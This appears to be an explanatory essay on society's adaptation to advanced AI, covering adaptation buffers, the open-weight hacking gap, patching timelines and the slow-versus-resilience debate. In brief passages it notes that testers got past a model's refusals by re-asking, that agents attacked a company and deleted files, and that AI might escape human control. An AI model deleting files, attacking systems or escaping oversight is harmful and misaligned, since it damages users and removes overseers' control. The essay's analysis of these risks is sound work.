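AI is most likely to strengthen collective learning where people still practise a skill, publish what they find and check what they are told. The best evidence of improvement comes from Go, where competition keeps people doing all three. Hospitals have no such competition, so their doctors can rely on AI every day, and a missed growth may go undetected for years. The colonoscopy study is too weak to prove that doctors who rely on AI lose skill, but a hospital wouldn't notice if they did unless it sometimes had them work without it.

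The evidence on publishing is stronger. Programmers have largely stopped asking questions in one of their main public forums, though some of what they used to share there now spreads in other ways. It would seriously harm society if people also stopped publicly sharing what they learn about AI's failures. If one office finds that an agent deletes files under certain conditions and tells only the chatbot, other offices will have to find out by losing files themselves.

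Checking may become the main bottleneck, because AI agents can produce results far faster than people can verify them. A researcher who took one working day to check each of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study would need more than six years. The agents briefly explained each method and other AI systems screened the code, which makes her task easier, but she would still have to decide when to trust those systems.

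Some faults also take longer to study. Chen and colleagues warn that dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days, so safety research could improve more slowly than AI's abilities. An agent running half-hour experiments one after another can finish 96 in two days. If each took three days, the same 96 would take more than nine months. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would grow about fivefold in that time. Researchers could run some experiments side by side, but that would cost more and leave less chance for each to build on the last.

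## What could speed up adaptation or give it more time?

When checking takes longer than inventing, people can prepare safeguards sooner or delay dangerous capabilities. Most proposals for AI do some of both.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that society should prepare for advanced AI because the cost of building it keeps falling. By one estimate, OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As models of a given ability get cheaper, more people can build them, and governments can't sensibly supervise them all. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and anyone who has a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Bernardi and colleagues would still keep controls on AI models, much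 as governments facing climate change cut emissions as well as build flood defences.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Controls on AI models act on development and spread. Society can adapt at the later stages by making dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), stopping it from doing harm (defence), or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy).

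They also describe a three-step cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring the results. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a hospital. To assess the risk, researchers work out how such an attack might happen. The group's AI could find a flaw in the hospital's software and use it to shut down records and scanners, and patients could die because treatment comes too late. Researchers then estimate how likely this is from tests of new models, data on how people use them, and reports of earlier incidents.

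The next step is to list possible responses and compare what they cost, how well they work and how much useful activity they prevent. For avoidance, countries could agree to prosecute such attackers wherever they are. For defence, software makers could use AI to find and repair flaws, and hospitals could warn each other about attacks. For remedy, hospitals could keep backup systems and practise restoring their records.

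Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on a country's hospitals each year, half of them succeed, and each success shuts a hospital for ten days. The country loses 500 hospital-days a year. If avoidance cuts the attempts to 80, defence cuts the success rate to a quarter, and remedy cuts each closure to four days, the country loses 80. Together the three measures prevent 84 percent of the loss, while remedy, the most effective of them in this example, would prevent 60 percent on its own.

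The last step is to carry out the measures, check whether they work, and expand, change or drop them. Then the cycle starts again, because the threat changes too. If AI let attackers make six times as many attempts, the country in the example would again lose 480 hospital-days a year.

Bernardi and colleagues admit that knowing what to do isn't enough, since societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was well understood. They also warn that some harms could become permanent while people are still organising a response.

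The framework is less convincing for another of the paper's examples, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until people can't effectively oversee them. The proposed remedy is that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities act against companies. That works only while the agencies still have the power to do it and can tell which decisions are harmful.

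### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the same fall in costs. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' parameters and building in safeguards. She agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic, but doubts that anyone could keep dangerous models from spreading for more than a couple of years.

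Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. The best model costs more to train each year, so only a few companies can build it and governments can watch them. But a model with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to build. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

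She therefore recommends using the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can teach power companies about the coming attacks, build new defensive software, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay wide access, for example by keeping their newest models private for some months. Researchers can forecast capabilities so that people start preparing earlier. In 2025 she thought society had already entered the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

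She doesn't promise that this will work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control, because people have long dealt with criminals who have new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### How long is the buffer?

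One can estimate the buffer by comparing open-weight models with the closed models that companies keep on their own computers. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as a closed one released in February, it is four months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made this comparison in May 2026 using an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did the same for hacking in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on separate hacking skills and on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The table adds earlier and later results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

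| Test | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, October 2025 | Leading models, on average | About 3 |
| Epoch's general index, May 2026 | Leading models, on average | 4 |
| AISI, separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, separate hacking skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
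| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

It isn't clear whether the buffer is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so that gap has narrowed by its tests. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability has widened slightly.

The true gap may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. If that holds for Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be closer to eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that such comparisons usually run every model in the same simple setup, without the software tools its developers trained it to use.

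Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models had followed with their usual lag, they would have caught up between August and November, though AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether this would happen. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

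A cheap open-weight model can still be useful to attackers. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker can afford many failures. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI usually got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

### What can defenders finish in that time?

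A well-staffed software maker can fix many security bugs in four months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 423 in April 2026, which would have taken almost a year and a half at the old rate. Mythos Preview, an AI model, found 271 of the bugs in a single release of the browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 20 years.

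Mozilla's engineers had already built a system that used earlier models to search for bugs and test whether each one was real, so they only had to switch to the new model. More than 100 people wrote code to fix the bugs, and others sorted the reports and tested the fixes.

Some older work also helped. Researchers had found several ways to break out of Firefox's protected area using one technique, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block them all, without knowing that an AI model would test the change. Mozilla's engineers later saw the AI try that technique many times and fail.

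Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this experience that defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively". That may be true for Firefox's developers, but users also need to receive the fixes in time. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla can reduce this danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users.

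Hospitals are much slower. Suppose the maker of a program that a thousand hospitals use needs two months to find and repair its flaws, and that every 32 days after that, half of the hospitals still at risk install the repair. About 270 hospitals would still be open to attack at the end of a four-month buffer, compared with about 40 at the end of a seven-month one. The 32 days are Verizon's median for devices such as firewalls, and real hospitals would probably do worse, since organisations leave many flaws unrepaired.

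Attackers also have less to coordinate. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. But open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

### How to measure adaptation

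*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well a country could cope with AI-assisted cyber, chemical or biological attacks. It uses indicators, such as the share of government bodies that meet security rules, so that a country doesn't have to wait for a disaster to find out. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to companies that deploy AI agents.

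| Category | What it covers | Example from Australia | Example for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely or worse | 97.1 percent internet penetration | How much its agents may do without approval |
| Coping capacity | Response and recovery just after a shock | A national cyber response centre, open day and night | Ways to stop an agent quickly |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term changes that reduce the risk | Only 15 percent of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 | Public reports of incidents |

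Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia and found several weaknesses, such as having no rule that companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA. But they couldn't decide whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no standard to judge it against and hadn't collected the same data for other countries.

Australia's results also show how misleading a single indicator can be. An international cyber security index put the country in its top group, "role-modelling", in the same year that 85 percent of government bodies failed to meet their own requirements. A country can get a good rating for having a written strategy and a response centre even if its offices haven't installed their updates.

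In one of their less prominent findings, Gandhi and colleagues found no sign that the Australian government used databases of AI incidents, and suggested that it might not be seeing AI failures systematically. The government was slow to discover the Medicare intrusion the next June, which fits that concern. One case can't validate an indicator, but it suggests that incident reporting deserves more weight than the number of software developers in a country, which the framework also counts.

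Simons and colleagues chose 16 indicators and looked for evidence of them in 21 of Microsoft's public documents. Microsoft did well where resilience also helps it sell products, as with security software and controls on what an agent may access. It disclosed less where a commitment could cost it money or invite blame, such as firm limits on risk, a duty to shut agents down in an emergency, or compensation for people its agents harm. Because the method relies on published documents, it can't show whether Microsoft keeps its promises or has safeguards it doesn't mention, so for now a high score is mostly evidence of good documentation. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies that score well later have fewer or milder incidents.

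### Which programmes have money and results?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, judged that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. One of its explanations, as Simons and colleagues summarise it, is that the benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for these efforts. For example, a hospital that reports an attack helps every other hospital, but it is the only one that gets the bad publicity.

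Software security has the best results so far. DARPA's contest for AI systems that repair software offered $29.5 million in prizes, and the finalists agreed to publish their tools. The contest and Mozilla's count of repaired bugs are evidence of work done, but they don't yet show that attackers are succeeding less often.

Programmes for the rest of society have produced less so far. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's wider risks, starting with about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. In October 2025 OpenAI's non-profit foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but didn't say how much would go to each or how soon it would spend the money. Meanwhile, in September 2025 the American government stopped funding a centre that warned states and towns about cyber attacks, a kind of information sharing that Bernardi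 and colleagues recommend.

Simons and colleagues add that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. People who had no say in how a company released its product may then be responsible for coping with it.

### The case for slowing AI

If defenders can't finish in time, developers could slow down. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that a somewhat slower pace might be better, so that society could get the transition right. In July the letter "Pacing the Frontier" also argued for slowing down. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for an extra year or two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators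 without waiting for anyone else, but evaluators alone don't slow AI development.

More time could make a large difference. In the hospital example, three extra months cut the number of exposed hospitals from about 270 to 40. More time also helps people find out which dangers are real, so they waste less effort on those that aren't.

Whether a slowdown gives defenders more time depends on who slows down. Suppose the leading companies are six months ahead of open-weight developers and stop for a year while everyone else carries on. After six months the others catch up and the buffer is gone, so the next new capability may appear first in a model that anyone can download. In practice the others would probably slow down too, since many of them learn from the leaders' methods and train on answers from the leaders' models. If everyone stopped for a year, the buffer would stay at six months, and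 defenders would have an extra year to deal with existing capabilities.

Competition from rivals is therefore the most serious objection to slowing down. Hassabis said that slowing down would take coordination, and Amodei said at the same event that competition with other countries made an enforceable agreement very hard. Toner's distinction between the frontier and fixed abilities offers some hope, because training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are much easier to track than a few chips in a basement. She thinks that features built into chips might one day help the United States and China check whether each is keeping an agreement, though much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

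Slowing down would also delay benefits. If a future model would help find a cure for a disease, a year's delay would mean that some patients die before the cure arrives. But society is still learning to use the models it already has, and if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor think, delaying frontier models by a year would at first make little difference to most hospitals and firms. Scientists who use each new model at once would lose more. The loss would grow with the length of the delay, and it would be hard to count the patients whom an unreleased model would have helped.

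Extra time can also be wasted. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The leading developers carried on, so nobody learned what society would have done with the time. The technical standards for Europe's AI Act recently weren't ready in time, which isn't encouraging. An extra year would do little for a hospital with nobody to install updates. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 used the time well, agreeing on how to contain their experiments. A pause in AI would be easier to defend if its supporters said in advance what work had to be finished before it ended.

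### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience instead. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat the policy and leave a society that had relied on it badly unprepared. They also expect such a policy to become stricter over time. To keep capable models from spreading, a government would have to license them, restrict open-weight models and perhaps control what researchers publish.

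The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later lifted most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This history is a good warning about overreach, but encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while an AI model that finds software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders.

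Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with older security tools fits better. Fuzzers are programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, and they have long done this far faster than any person could. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them well because they knew their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

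They are open to mild restrictions. They say that testing models before release could give defenders more time and that limits on access might help in the short run. This is close to Toner's position.

The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is who will do the work, and they are frank about this. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, but to make a country more resilient, legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and towns have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think American government is bad at this, and they suspect that is partly why restrictions look attractive. They also see an advantage in resilience imposing no costs on AI companies. But unless governments charge those companies, mostly taxpayers and the hospitals themselves will pay.

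### Release early or slow down?

People who believe society can adapt may support opposite policies. Altman has long argued for releasing models early and in steps, because society learns by using them. Amodei wants to slow AI development so that society has time to learn. In September Altman agreed with him that companies need to pace the development of frontier AI, so one person can find both arguments convincing. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, but mainly to give society more time to prepare.

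Part of the disagreement is about whether people can learn what they need without a public release. OpenAI discovered much of GPT-3's misuse only after release, but Mozilla found weaknesses in Firefox with a model that the public couldn't use. Early release is also much riskier when nobody can reverse it. A company can withdraw a chatbot or change its filters, but as AISI notes, it can't take back an open-weight model once people have copied it.

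Giving defenders a model before everyone else combines the two policies, since defenders learn from it while the public waits. But the company then has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic started with large software companies, whose repairs can protect millions of people. A small hospital that runs old software from a maker outside the programme doesn't benefit, and it may not learn about flaws in that software until an attacker has found them.
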